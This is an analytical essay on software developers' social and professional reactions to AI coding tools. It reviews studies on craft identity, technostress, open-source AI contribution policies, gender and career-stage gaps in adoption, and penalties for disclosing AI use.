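Some doubts about AI are hard to raise at a staff meeting because they concern how people feel about their work rather than a fault in the tool. A developer can report that the coding agent miscalculated a fee, but it is harder for her to tell a director that the work no longer feels like her own. When Alami and colleagues showed their findings to the Danish software professionals they had interviewed, one replied that people had discussed some of them "in the corridors and during lunches" but never openly.

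### Losing a job and losing a profession

Fear of losing a job is about income and security, while a threat to professional identity is about whether the work still fits how people see themselves. In *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, Melegati (2026) calls the effort people put into building, revising or giving up this self-image "identity work".

Either threat can exist without the other. If Dorota's employer guaranteed her job for ten years, she would stop fearing dismissal but would still spend her days checking machine-written code. A freelancer who programs only for the money might worry about losing work to AI but have no attachment to writing code.

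Alami and colleagues found worries about both professional identity and job security. A lead engineer told them that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was", and that now he prompted an AI and read the result. A test manager said that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". She avoided the more advanced AI tools at work because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for someone in her role. A promise of no layoffs might change the test manager's behaviour, but it would do little for the engineer. The researchers likewise note that training teaches people to use the tools but doesn't give them back the part of the job they valued.

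All ten software engineers interviewed showed signs of a disrupted craft identity, as did one of the three architects, but none of the three testers or five managers did. The researchers attribute this to AI taking over the work in which engineers exercise their skill, while mostly assisting the others. Anyone who voiced the feeling once was counted, so the counts don't measure how strong it was. The interviewers also asked people how they felt about the change to their role, which made the subject likely to come up. Of the 21 people interviewed, 19 had worked in software for at least ten years, so the results are weak evidence about people who learned to program with AI.

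### Which skills become scarce

A skill brings status when other people need it and few have it. An agent that writes routine code therefore lowers the standing of someone known for writing it quickly, even if the agent helps that person get more done. One senior engineer told Alami and colleagues that he used to be proud of his keyboard shortcuts and how well he could navigate the code, but that neither mattered much now.

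Other skills become scarcer. Suppose Dorota's team sends 100 changes to payment code for review each month, and only Henrik and one colleague can judge whether they are safe. If the agent raises the number to 150, each of them has 75 to judge instead of 50. Henrik could become more important to the team because of a tool he looks down on, but only until an agent could review payment code as well as he does.

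The same tool can both raise and lower a person's view of himself. An architect in the Danish study described suddenly having "a developer in my back pocket" because he could now build prototypes himself. He also called himself "just a prompt monkey" and complained that AI was taking away the fun parts.

Testers may have the most to gain from AI. Melegati cites a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, which found that being treated as a second-class citizen was one of the main drawbacks of a testing career. If developers spend more of their time checking generated code, testers' expertise could become more valuable, or developers could inherit the low status of testing. Melegati proposes studies to test this but has no results yet. Alami and colleagues cite Stephen Barley's older research on hospital radiology departments, which found that CT scanners changed who counted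 as an expert as well as what the staff did.

### What developers hand over and what they guard

The most detailed evidence on which work developers want to keep doing themselves comes from *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025 the researchers emailed a survey to 8,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers, and 1,193 answered. After removing incomplete and careless responses and 24 people who had never used AI tools, they had 860 left. Random invitations are better than an open call, but about 85% of those invited did not reply, and the results leave out people who had avoided AI altogether.

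The survey listed 20 tasks in five categories, and each participant answered for at most three categories. Participants rated each task in those categories on how much it mattered, how well it fitted their interests and sense of identity, how accountable they felt for it, and how demanding it was. They also rated how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they used it. The table gives the share who agreed that a task mattered and that it fitted their identity.

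| Task | Matters | Fits identity | Wish for AI support, compared with other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98% | 97% | High |
| System design | 98% | 91% | Low |
| Testing | 97% | 59% | High |
| Setting up environments | 86% | 42% | High |
| Documentation | 85% | 31% | High |
| Communicating with stakeholders | 81% | 35% | Low |
| Mentoring and onboarding | 69% | 70% | Low |

Developers most wanted to hand over the dull parts of their work. One listed standard code, build configurations and test cases, "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Others wanted AI to maintain existing systems while they built new features. Developers wanted to keep mentoring for themselves because they saw it as a relationship and because, as one said, it also teaches the mentor. Many gave similar reasons for keeping AI out of conversations with clients. In system design, they mostly doubted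 that AI understood enough of the context.

The table also shows that identity alone doesn't determine which tasks people want to keep for themselves. Coding fits developers' identity better than any other task, yet they want a lot of help with it, keeping the problem-solving and leaving the typing to AI. Developers also don't want AI to talk to stakeholders, though that task fits few people's identity.

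Choudhuri and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to openness and use, holding the other ratings constant. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

| A one-step rise in | Change in openness to AI | Change in use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| How much the task matters | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| How well it fits identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
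| How demanding it is | +0.12 | +0.09 |

Identity is the only one of the four factors associated with less openness to AI, but the effect is small. If answers typically vary by about one point on the five-point scale, openness would be about a tenth of a point lower for a task that fits a developer's identity much better than average. Previous experience with AI mattered more, at +0.19 for openness and +0.41 for use.

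Developers are less open to AI on the tasks closest to their professional identity, yet they use it more on those tasks. The researchers think developers use AI to improve their craft while refusing to give up ownership of it. But developers may also spend more hours on the work they identify with, which gives them more chances to use AI for it. The analysis adjusts for experience but not for hours, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

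Coding agents were still a minority tool in July 2025, and developers may since have changed which work they keep from AI. Mentoring could also shrink even if developers keep AI out of it. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, argue that junior developers who take their questions to a chatbot will have fewer of the conversations they used to learn from, making the work "faster, but lonelier". This is a prediction, since their position paper presents no new data.

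### Strain from tools that keep changing

Technostress is the strain of adapting to new technology. Researchers usually divide it by cause: more or faster work, intrusion into private life, difficulty learning the tools, fear of being replaced, and constant change. The 121 software professionals who answered de Souza Santos and colleagues described all of these except intrusion into private life.

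When asked about difficult experiences with AI, 63 respondents said it made software harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 said it created extra work. Another 29 mentioned the strain of adapting to the tools or their limits, and 13 reported no difficulty. When asked how AI had changed their technical work, 58 described a shift from writing code to checking and correcting it, while only 22 described losing ownership or control of code they were still responsible for.

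Fewer than one in five mentioned something close to the identity loss that every engineer in the Danish study expressed. Part of the difference must come from the method, because a 50-minute interview draws out feelings that a written answer about difficulties may leave out. The participants also differed, as about 62% of the 121 had five years' experience or less and may have had less time to build an identity around writing code by hand.

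The Danish company changed its AI tools while people were still learning them. It introduced GitHub Copilot, dropped it after three months because of complaints about quality, and replaced it with Claude Code and Claude Desktop. It also defined five levels of "AI maturity", with agents at the top, and had staff assess themselves. One engineer wondered how he could settle into a consistent way of working when so much kept changing.

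Besides uncertainty and the disruption of craft, Alami and colleagues identified anxiety about accountability, heavier mental effort, and a loss of meaning and satisfaction. Asked how he dealt with the extra mental burden, one lead engineer said, "I don't. I just keep going." Others coped by checking every line, setting aside time to code by hand to keep the skill, or deciding that their job had always been to deliver software, not to write code.

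### When the work becomes more enjoyable

Many developers enjoy coding with AI agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on observations of experienced developers using agents and a survey of others. Survey respondents rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at an average of 5.11 out of 6. One developer said it was "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". Agents reduced stress for some and helped others get closer to the software they wanted to make. These developers generally liked to direct the agents, and used them for ideas as well as code. People who dislike agents are less likely to take part in a study of agent users, so the average probably overstates how much developers in general enjoy using them.

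Some engineers also take on larger work with AI. One in the Danish study said he could now do "big, big, big tasks", though he was anxious about whether he could stand behind the results.

An experiment described in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* suggests that people can enjoy using AI and still feel less attached to the result. Yidan Yin and colleagues recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management. Each did a writing task like those in their job, either without AI, by working on their own ideas with AI, or by copying and pasting its output. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

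After the first task, people who had copied and pasted AI output felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who had written by hand. They were also nearly 10% less confident in their own ability and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. When they then had to write by hand, they were 21% less satisfied than people who had written by hand both times, and their confidence and sense of meaning had not recovered. People who had used AI to work on their own ideas scored about the same as those who had written by hand.

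The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so "had not recovered" means only that people had not recovered a few minutes later, and Yin's warning about long-term alienation goes well beyond the data. Pasting in an answer may also feel more pointless when people are told to do it than when they choose to. And a developer who reviews an agent's work line by line falls somewhere between the two AI groups. Still, the result helps explain how agents can score 5.11 out of 6 for enjoyment while engineers complain that the product no longer feels like theirs, since enjoyment and ownership can move in opposite directions.

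### Rules for AI-written code in open source

Open-source projects take code from strangers, so some maintainers have written rules on AI use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of these policies by hand. Despite some well-known bans, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and explaining the change. Most popular projects have no such policy. The researchers found them in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories they searched.

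Projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the 281 policies, 78 forbid AI-written comments, discussions or reviews, and only 39 permit them. Some projects that welcome AI-written code still insist on human conversation, much as the Microsoft developers wanted help with coding but not with mentoring.

Arguments for restricting AI-written code because of its quality weaken as the tools improve, and legal arguments weaken once courts and legislators settle who owns AI output. Arguments about identity, or about the kind of community a project's members want, could still apply after both changes.

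QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, banned AI-generated contributions on legal grounds. Its contributors must sign a certificate that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's *Code provenance* argued that nobody could be sure of this for AI output, because the law had not settled its copyright and licence status. The project still allowed people to use AI for research and debugging, as long as they kept its output out of their contributions.

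In May 2026 a QEMU developer, Paolo Bonzini, in *[PATCH] docs/devel*, proposed relaxing the ban. He pointed out that projects accepting AI-assisted code had so far avoided serious legal trouble, and that better tools had made an absolute ban harder to justify. Under his proposal, AI could help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, which are easy to undo, while core code would need a maintainer's agreement. Bonzini also wanted to protect reviewers, because AI makes changes easier to write but not to understand. He proposed easing the rule once the legal risk looked smaller, which suggests that the legal reason for the ban was sincere and not a respectable cover for dislike of AI.

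The Zig programming language project bans AI-written code and prose. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro, the Zig Software Foundation's vice president of community, explains that helping a newcomer often takes the maintainers more effort than making the change themselves. They do it because they are betting on the person, who may become a trusted contributor, rather than on the first piece of code. Cro also complains that AI users sent code that didn't compile, first contributions of 10,000 lines, and replies that plainly came from a chatbot after the sender had denied using one.

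Cro accepts that someone could use AI and be a good contributor. But Zig already receives more contributions than it can review, and he sees no reason to take a chance on AI users when there are plenty of other contributors. Better tools would resolve his complaints about quality, but they wouldn't show maintainers whether a newcomer understands the code. Cro presents his argument as strategy, but it is close to an identity argument because Zig is meant to be a place where engineers improve their thinking.

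A ban on AI contributions can turn away useful work, but the best-known example is weak. The makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, made their own version of Zig's compiler that compiles Bun four times as fast. Willison (2026) reports that, because of Zig's ban, they didn't plan to offer the change to the project. A core contributor to Zig replied that the project would have refused it anyway, because it had implications for the language itself.

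Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, may use AI assistance. According to the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a person must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. Only people may sign the Developer Certificate of Origin. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rules to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, who agreed that human accountability was not negotiable.

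Linux and QEMU use the same certificate. QEMU concluded that contributors couldn't safely sign it for AI output, while Linux lets them sign and holds them responsible for the consequences. Bonzini's proposal suggests that a project might hesitate to follow Linux because a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time.

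### The programmers who doubted compilers

Programmers have defended their craft against automation before. In the early 1950s, most of them wrote instructions for a particular machine, one at a time. A compiler produces those instructions automatically from a program written in something closer to algebra. John Backus led the IBM team that built the Fortran compiler, which reached its first customers in 1957.

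In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1980), Backus recalled that many programmers saw themselves as "a priesthood guarding skills and mysteries" beyond ordinary people. They welcomed tools for clerical drudgery but mocked the idea that a mechanical process could write an efficient program. Developers today who want AI to write their test cases but leave the design to them draw a similar line, though they mock the technology less.

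The doubters had evidence, since earlier systems for automatic coding could make programs run five or ten times slower. According to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II and III* (1978), his team worked hard on speed because it feared that programmers would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. The team's 1957 paper describes a user who wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding it by hand would have taken three days and that the result would not have been noticeably faster. A year later, more than half of 26 computer centres surveyed used Fortran for most of their problems. These figures come from Fortran's developers, and Backus was describing his critics two decades after he had won the argument.

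The story is a good reason not to treat experts' confidence as proof that a machine can't do their work, particularly when their standing depends on the work being hard. It also shows that opinion can change quickly once the results are good enough, and that different skills can become valuable. Knowing a machine's instructions came to matter less, and far more people became programmers.

But a Fortran programmer still wrote out every step of the calculation and could call the program their own. A coding agent takes over the writing, which the Danish engineers said had made them engineers. Compilers also follow fixed rules, so programmers learned to trust the output without reading it and kept the program they had written. An English instruction to an agent leaves many decisions open, and the team usually keeps the code and discards the instruction. Somebody then has to understand code that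 nobody on the team wrote.

The compiler story is famous partly because the sceptics were wrong. In 1981 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, about tools that were supposed to let businesses build software without them, but the number of programmers kept growing for decades. People who doubted that those tools would replace programmers were right, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss their doubts by citing Fortran.

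## Which groups are more accepting, and who is judged more harshly?

Developers who have spent decades writing code by hand use AI a little less than newer developers, but the difference is smaller than one would expect from the arguments about craft. How much a group uses and likes AI is also separate from how harshly its members are judged for using it. A group can adopt AI eagerly and still lose standing for it, or avoid it for reasons unrelated to colleagues' opinions.

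### Women try the tools less

The best data on gender come from the company where Acar, Gai and their co-authors ran their code-review experiment. In 2024 the company installed its own coding assistant on every engineer's work computer and promoted it to all of them. Acar and colleagues followed 28,698 engineers for a year, and by the end 41% had tried the assistant at least once. Among women the figure was 31%, compared with 43% among men, according to Çıtak. Among engineers aged 40 or over, it was 39%.

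Everyone had the tool, so unequal access cannot explain the difference between men and women. They could still have been doing different work, since the published figures don't show whether they wrote the same kinds of code.

Whether the gap grew over the year depends on the measure. It widened from four percentage points in the first month, when 9% of men and 5% of women had tried the assistant, to twelve after a year. But the relative gap shrank, since women were 44% less likely than men to have tried it in the first month and 28% less likely after a year. The gap in percentage points tends to widen while a tool is spreading, and it can narrow only once most men have it.

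Engineers who had tried the assistant did not necessarily use it much. Among them, the median man copied 34 lines of its code during the year and the median woman copied 15. Those aged 32 or over sent a median of 240 prompts, compared with 424 for younger engineers. The two age groups differed little in whether they tried the tool and more in how much they used it, but individuals in both groups varied so widely that age was a poor predictor of any one engineer's use.

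Women's adoption of generative AI in general is about 25% lower than men's, according to a 2025 working paper by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, cited in Fortune (2026). For example, if 40% of men use it, 30% of women do. The paper pools earlier studies, so the figure does not depend on one employer, and it is close to the 28% at the technology company.

Neither figure can show whether the gap is closing now. The company's data end in December 2024, Koning's average combines studies from different dates, and both predate the widespread use of coding agents. As use approaches 100% in a workplace, a gap in who has ever tried AI must shrink. This has presumably happened at Microsoft, where nearly all the engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment used AI to write code. But a gap in how heavily people use it could persist.

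The gap is not universal. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026) surveyed 178 students, and the women reported using Copilot's code autofill more than the men did and finding it more useful. The study compared many features across many traits, so a few differences would appear by chance. Still, it suggests that women learning to program in a course that uses the tool are not necessarily reluctant to use it.

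### Why women hold back

Fear of being judged is one explanation. In the survey of 919 engineers at the technology company, women agreed slightly more than men that their manager would think less of their coding if they used AI (averaging 1.96 versus 1.75 on a seven-point scale). Each extra point of agreement was associated with 24% lower odds of having used the assistant.

Those two numbers together explain little of the gap. A difference of 0.21 points would lower women's odds of using the tool by about 6%, but their odds were actually 40% lower (31% against 43%). A single blunt question measures fear imprecisely, so fear could explain more of the gap than this, but most of the gap probably has other causes.

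One possible explanation is that women see AI as riskier than men do. Fortune (2026) reports that political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein found this difference both in jobs that AI is likely to help and in jobs that it might automate. The difference remained when they compared women and men in similar positions, so it probably isn't only because women more often hold vulnerable jobs.

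Women also seem to enjoy the change less. Sugue reports that in Adaptavist's survey of 1,000 developers, 52% of women said AI was making software development less enjoyable, compared with 40% of all respondents. If a fifth of the respondents were women, the figure for men would be about 37%. With 200 women, the margin of error would be about seven points even in a random sample, so the 15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The question didn't cover the reasons. Some women may dislike the tools, and others may dislike having to prove again that they can do the job.

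### The price women pay

The code-review experiment gives that second worry some support. Reviewers rated a woman's competence 0.83 points lower on an 11-point scale when they believed she had used AI, and a man's 0.41 points lower. LeadDev gives the same results as drops of 13% and 6%. The averages that Çıtak reports imply roughly these ratings:

| Supposed author of the code | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
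|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 |
| A woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 |

A woman who wrote the code alone got about the same rating as a man who had help from AI. Reviewers also credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%, although this gap did not account for the whole difference in competence ratings.

The experiment clearly shows that AI use lowered ratings and that women were rated lower than men, but it only suggests that AI use hurt women more. Although the AI penalty was about twice as large for women, the difference of 0.42 points is within the margin of error of about 0.48, with about 256 reviewers for each version of the author.

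The most severe raters were men who had not adopted the assistant. They rated a woman 1.79 points, or 26%, lower when she used AI. Dorota and Henrik are such a pair, so by these figures she has good reason to leave the agent out of her descriptions. The estimate is rough, because only about 75 such men would have rated each version of the author if the reviewers had adopted the assistant at the same rate as the rest of the company.

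Acar and colleagues write in their abstract that the penalty was more severe for older workers as well as women, but according to Çıtak's fuller account, the experiment varied only the author's gender and use of AI. The evidence about age in that account comes from the survey, in which engineers aged 32 or over expected slightly more harm than younger ones did (1.96 against 1.77). That expectation doesn't show that older engineers were in fact judged more harshly.

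Code reviewers treated some groups worse even before developers used chatbots. Butler and colleagues cite a study of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which authors who were women, non-White or older met more pushback than others of the same seniority and tenure. They also cite research on the code-hosting site GitHub, where women's pull requests were accepted more often than men's when the author's gender was hidden, and less often when it was visible. Their own experiment at Microsoft can't show whether AI adds to these disparities, because they kept the author's gender ambiguous.

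### Does AI use set off stereotypes?

Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, propose that people from groups whose competence others already doubt worry about confirming that doubt, so some of them use AI to check a draft or polish an email. In their account, readers can't tell how much of the result is the writer's own, so they rely on stereotypes to judge it. An executive who used AI seems efficient, while a woman engineer seems dependent on it. She then has to spend time proving that she could have done the work herself, which the executive doesn't have to do.

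The article contains no new data, but some of the evidence it cites fits the idea that some groups are judged more harshly over AI use. This includes a survey suggesting that teachers falsely accuse Black students of AI plagiarism more than twice as often as white students. An experiment by Chatoo, which Fortune reported in May, also fits. People read the same AI-assisted résumé under a man's or a woman's name, and one of them excused the man because he "just needed a bit of help putting it together". Chatoo's summary was that people question men's effort and women's integrity. The quoted remark can illustrate that difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

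Dupree and Liang expect some people from low-status groups to use AI for protection, others to refuse it and others to hide their use. Both high and low use would fit the theory, so a group's level of use can't test it. The theory makes a more specific prediction about judgment, which is that the penalty for using AI should be larger for groups that people think are less able.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* tested that prediction in a preregistered experiment and found little support for it. In the experiment, 1,030 Americans each rated three advertisements for family doctors, one White, one Black and one Asian. The advertisements randomly varied the doctors' gender, whether they were younger or older, and whether they used AI for diagnosis and therapy or never did. Doctors who used AI did worse on all ten measures. For example, people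 would travel less far to see them, pay them less, and more often want a second opinion. But the size of the penalty did not depend significantly on the doctor's gender, age or race. The strongest sign of a difference had a *p*-value of 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong in about 3% of tests. With three traits and ten measures, there were at least 30 tests, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

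This is stronger evidence against large differences than against modest ones. The doctor experiment had almost the same number of participants as the engineer experiment, so it too could easily have missed a gender difference as small as the one found for engineers. Its test by race was more precise, because each participant judged all three doctors. An unplanned analysis found one pattern by race. White and Asian participants penalised White doctors the most in ratings of warmth, which hardly fits the theory.

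Doctors are also an imperfect test of how gender stereotypes affect these judgements, because a medical licence shows that a woman has passed the exams, and a woman who submits code to a stranger has no such evidence beyond the code itself. Stereotypes may matter most in occupations where people doubt a group's ability at the task and credentials count for little, and programming is a likely example. However, the second experiment by Reif, Larrick and Soll found the same penalty for men and women across many occupations, even though participants had no licence to go on. The evidence suggests that nearly everyone is judged more harshly for disclosing AI use to sceptical strangers, and that women in software probably face a larger penalty.

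### Career stage

Newer developers use AI more, but they are not much fonder of it. Stack Overflow broke down its 2025 survey by years of work experience:

| Career stage | Use AI daily | Favourable | Trust its accuracy | Highly distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 39.5% | 52.8% | 37.4% | 19.7% |
| Early career (1–5 years) | 55.5% | 63.1% | 34.1% | 17.5% |
| Mid-career (5–10 years) | 52.8% | 62.7% | 33.1% | 19.7% |
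| Experienced (10 years or more) | 47.3% | 59.9% | 31.1% | 20.7% |

Daily use of AI is eight percentage points lower among experienced developers than among early-career developers, and favourable views are three points lower. But a slightly larger share of experienced developers is *very* favourable (23.9% against 22.8%), so the stereotype of the veteran who resents AI fits only some of them.

People learning to code use AI least and like it least, yet trust it most. They may use it less because their courses forbid it or because they want to learn by doing the exercises themselves. Their greater trust may come from having less practice at spotting its mistakes.

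Early-career developers were still more likely than experienced ones to use AI daily in February 2026. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a Stack Overflow survey designed with OpenAI that covered almost 900 people, found that 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, compared with 59% of mid-career and 56% of experienced developers. The gap between early-career and experienced developers had grown from eight points to twelve, but the groups were so small that the growth could be chance. When they want to learn something, 36% of early-career developers go to AI first, while 30% of experienced developers start with technical documentation and 29% with AI.

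Experienced developers may hold back partly because being good at programming doesn't automatically make them good at using agents. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) combines a survey with recorded sessions of "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI. One developer 14 years into his career called his knowledge of AI thin, and another with more than 20 years' experience found an early session with an agent "humbling". Some junior developers already had the habits that mattered, such as keeping a written plan and breaking the work into pieces. A senior developer who struggles with an agent in front of a trainee risks more than the trainee does, and so has a reason to practise alone or avoid practising.

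Juniors, however, start with less standing. At Microsoft, reviewers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when its supposed author was a junior. Senior reviewers did this no more than junior ones, so seniors weren't simply favouring their own rank. Using AI did not lower the junior's ratings further. That is reassuring for junior developers at companies where everyone uses AI, but other research found that evaluators are harder on novices than on established professionals when they think AI did the work.

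Butler and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the harsher treatment juniors get in real reviews is due to bias. At Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of heavy pushback than juniors. By putting that result and their own on a common scale, they suggest that bias could explain about a third of the difference, and real differences in the code and tasks the rest. They offer this only as an order of magnitude, because a rating in an experiment differs from an argument over a colleague's pull request.

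AI expectations have made about half of developers at every career stage more anxious about their long-term prospects. Adaptavist found this among 52% of early-career, 54% of mid-career and 57% of experienced developers, and if the three groups were of equal size, the five-point difference would be within the margin of error. Hostility to AI varies more with experience. Of mid-career and experienced developers, 40% would rid the world of AI, compared with 33% of the whole sample. If early-career developers made up a third of respondents, only about 19% of them would. Stack Overflow's numbers show no such divide, which may be because developers can dislike what AI is doing to their profession and still rate the tools they use favourably.

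### Managers and developers

In April 2026, Stack Overflow polled about 1,100 people and compared job titles, having asked mostly about developers a year earlier. It emphasised that bosses were now using agents too. Half of senior executives and 52% of software architects used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers.

The groups of executives and architects were probably tiny. The six percentages published for architects exactly match 27 people split 14, 7, 1, 1, 3 and 1, and the executives' percentages fit a group of 28. The margin of error for 28 people is about 18 points even with random sampling, so the executives' ten-point lead over developers could easily be due to chance.

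In the poll, three quarters of executives and 65% of engineering managers disagreed that cost was a barrier to using agents. Stack Overflow reports that engineering managers worried less than others about accuracy and security, while architects worried more. Its chart description gives engineering managers and students identical answers to five of the six questions and almost identical answers on cost. This is probably a mistake, so the exact figures for managers aren't safe to use.

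There is still good reason to expect managers to be more accepting. A developer's standing depends on code that colleagues inspect line by line, while an executive who drafts a strategy paper with AI is seldom judged on typing it. In the Danish interviews, all ten engineers showed a loss of craft and none of the five managers did. Managers are also further from the daily work. Atlassian (2025) reports that leaders and developers in its 2024 survey disagreed about what slowed developers down. A manager who thinks the main delay is writing code will welcome an agent more than a developer who thinks it is waiting for reviews.

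For executives, the larger social risk is looking behind the times, and using AI protects them from it. Developers also risk looking behind the times to their managers, but their peers may think less of them for using AI. A director who has only been praised for using AI may not understand why Dorota would hide that she uses it.

### Country and occupation

The widest gaps between groups of developers are between countries. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, for example, 56% of developers in India trusted AI's accuracy, compared with 22% in Germany.

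Differences in who answered could explain some of India's 23-point lead over the whole sample. Trust was 33% in the whole sample and 37% among people learning to code, so even if India's respondents were mostly beginners, that would add at most four or five points. The inclusion of people who don't use AI could matter more. If none of them trusted its accuracy, trust among users across all countries would be about 42%, nine points above the published figure. On these generous assumptions, the two effects together could explain a little over half of India's lead.

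The remaining differences between countries may reflect opinion, or they may reflect how people answer surveys, since people in some countries agree more readily or avoid the ends of a scale. Recruitment may also play a part, because the frequent Stack Overflow visitors who tend to answer its survey may be more typical of developers in some countries than in others. Many countries also have small samples. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, an average of 183 each, and most came from large countries. Weighting like that used by JetBrains can correct the worldwide total, but it can't make a country's volunteers typical of that country.

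The language of a survey also affects who answers it. The State of Devs 2026 site, run by Devographics, lists its Simplified Chinese translation as 76% complete, Japanese as 30%, Korean as 21% and Spanish as 20%. A Japanese developer who reads little English is less likely to finish such a survey, so the Japanese answers will lean towards people who work with foreign colleagues or English-language tools. They may think about AI more like Americans than other Japanese developers do, which would make the countries look more alike than they are. Translation could also make countries look more different on single questions, if a word such as "trust" has a stronger meaning in one language than in another.

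Still, some national differences are real. Pew's 25-country survey, which sampled the general public rather than visitors to a programming website, found Americans considerably more worried about AI than people in the median country.

It's much harder to say whether some countries punish AI use more. Reviewers at the Chinese technology company marked AI users down and those at Microsoft in the United States did not, but adoption explains this difference better than nationality does. The Chinese penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted the assistant, while nearly all of Microsoft's engineers had adopted AI. Adopters in the two countries behaved alike. A study that showed the same code to adopters and non-adopters in both countries would be far more convincing.

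Software workers stand out among occupations for their use of AI, as the Gallup and JetBrains figures showed, but use also varies with the employer's industry. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking, 26% in higher education and 17% in energy. Financial technology firms and banks both handle other people's money, so the difference between them probably has more to do with banks' older systems and stricter approval than with the danger of mistakes. Some of these groups must again have had very few respondents.

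The penalty for using AI seems to be larger for doctors than for engineers. Converted roughly to the same scale, the drop in perceived competence was about 0.47 for the American doctors, 0.31 for the engineers at the Chinese company and 0.07 for those at Microsoft, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The doctors' figure may be inflated because the comparison advertisement promised that the practice never used AI, which may itself have attracted patients. The studies also differ in that the patients were judging someone else's profession and the engineers were judging their own. Patients under 45 penalised AI use more than older patients did on nearly every measure. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that younger people will be more forgiving of professionals who use AI.

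## How much of the reaction is social, and how much is about the work?

A developer who doesn't use the company's coding assistant may be worried about what colleagues would think, or may have tried it and found it a waste of time. The usage figures look the same either way. One way to start separating the two is to ask developers for their reasons and check how well those reasons hold up, since a well-founded complaint needs less of a social explanation.

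### The reasons people give

People who like AI mostly mention speed. For *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 staff at a technology company in May 2025, and 44 of them estimated their productivity gain at 25% or more. Respondents used assistants for repetitive code, quick prototypes, documentation and understanding other people's code. Productivity was also the main benefit reported in the 35 earlier surveys the researchers reviewed.

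People who avoid AI have more varied reasons. In the summer of 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write programs for their research, nearly all of them in the United States (*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, 2025). Of those who had never used generative AI for programming or had given it up, 210 chose to explain why in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could count under several.

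| Reason for not using AI | People | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to build or keep their own skills | 45 | 21% |
| Ethical objections | 45 | 21% |
| Too little or too simple programming to need it | 42 | 20% |
| Saves no time | 41 | 20% |
| Makes errors | 40 | 19% |
| Existing tools are enough | 21 | 10% |
| Doesn't know the tools well enough | 19 | 9% |
| Privacy | 10 | 5% |
| Enjoys writing code | 9 | 4% |

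O'Brien and colleagues identified no theme about coworkers' opinions in the answers. The closest was a group of five people who thought AI had no place in professional programming. This fits the Pew survey, in which hardly anyone who avoided chatbots gave fear of judgment as a reason. But the researchers didn't ask about coworkers, and many of these scientists work without regular code review, so few coworkers would see how they wrote a program.

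Of the 45 people with ethical objections, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 the practices of AI companies. Some called training AI models theft or a breach of copyright. One scientist wrote that the environmental and social harm wasn't worth "the small amount of time they would save me". A tool that saved a lot of time might change that scientist's mind, but it wouldn't address the objection that the companies stole their training data.

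The complaints about errors and wasted time are related, because AI saves time only if checking and repairing its work takes less time than writing the code. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand. An assistant drafts it in two minutes, the developer checks it in ten, and a bad draft takes another 40 minutes to repair. If one draft in four is bad, the average is 22 minutes and the assistant saves time. If half are bad, the average is 32 minutes, which is slower than writing by hand. Two developers who work on different kinds of code can therefore correctly reach opposite opinions of the same tool.

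The scientists based their views mostly on ChatGPT in a browser, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Better tools could remove the complaints about errors, wasted time, obscure software packages and awkward integration. These make up 87 of the 302 reasons the researchers counted, or 29%. The rest, such as wanting to learn or objecting to the industry, don't depend much on how good the tools are.

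### Feeling faster and being faster

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Among the scientists who used AI, the best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Those who did less testing and code review also felt more productive. They may actually have been more productive, or they may have missed errors that testing would have caught.

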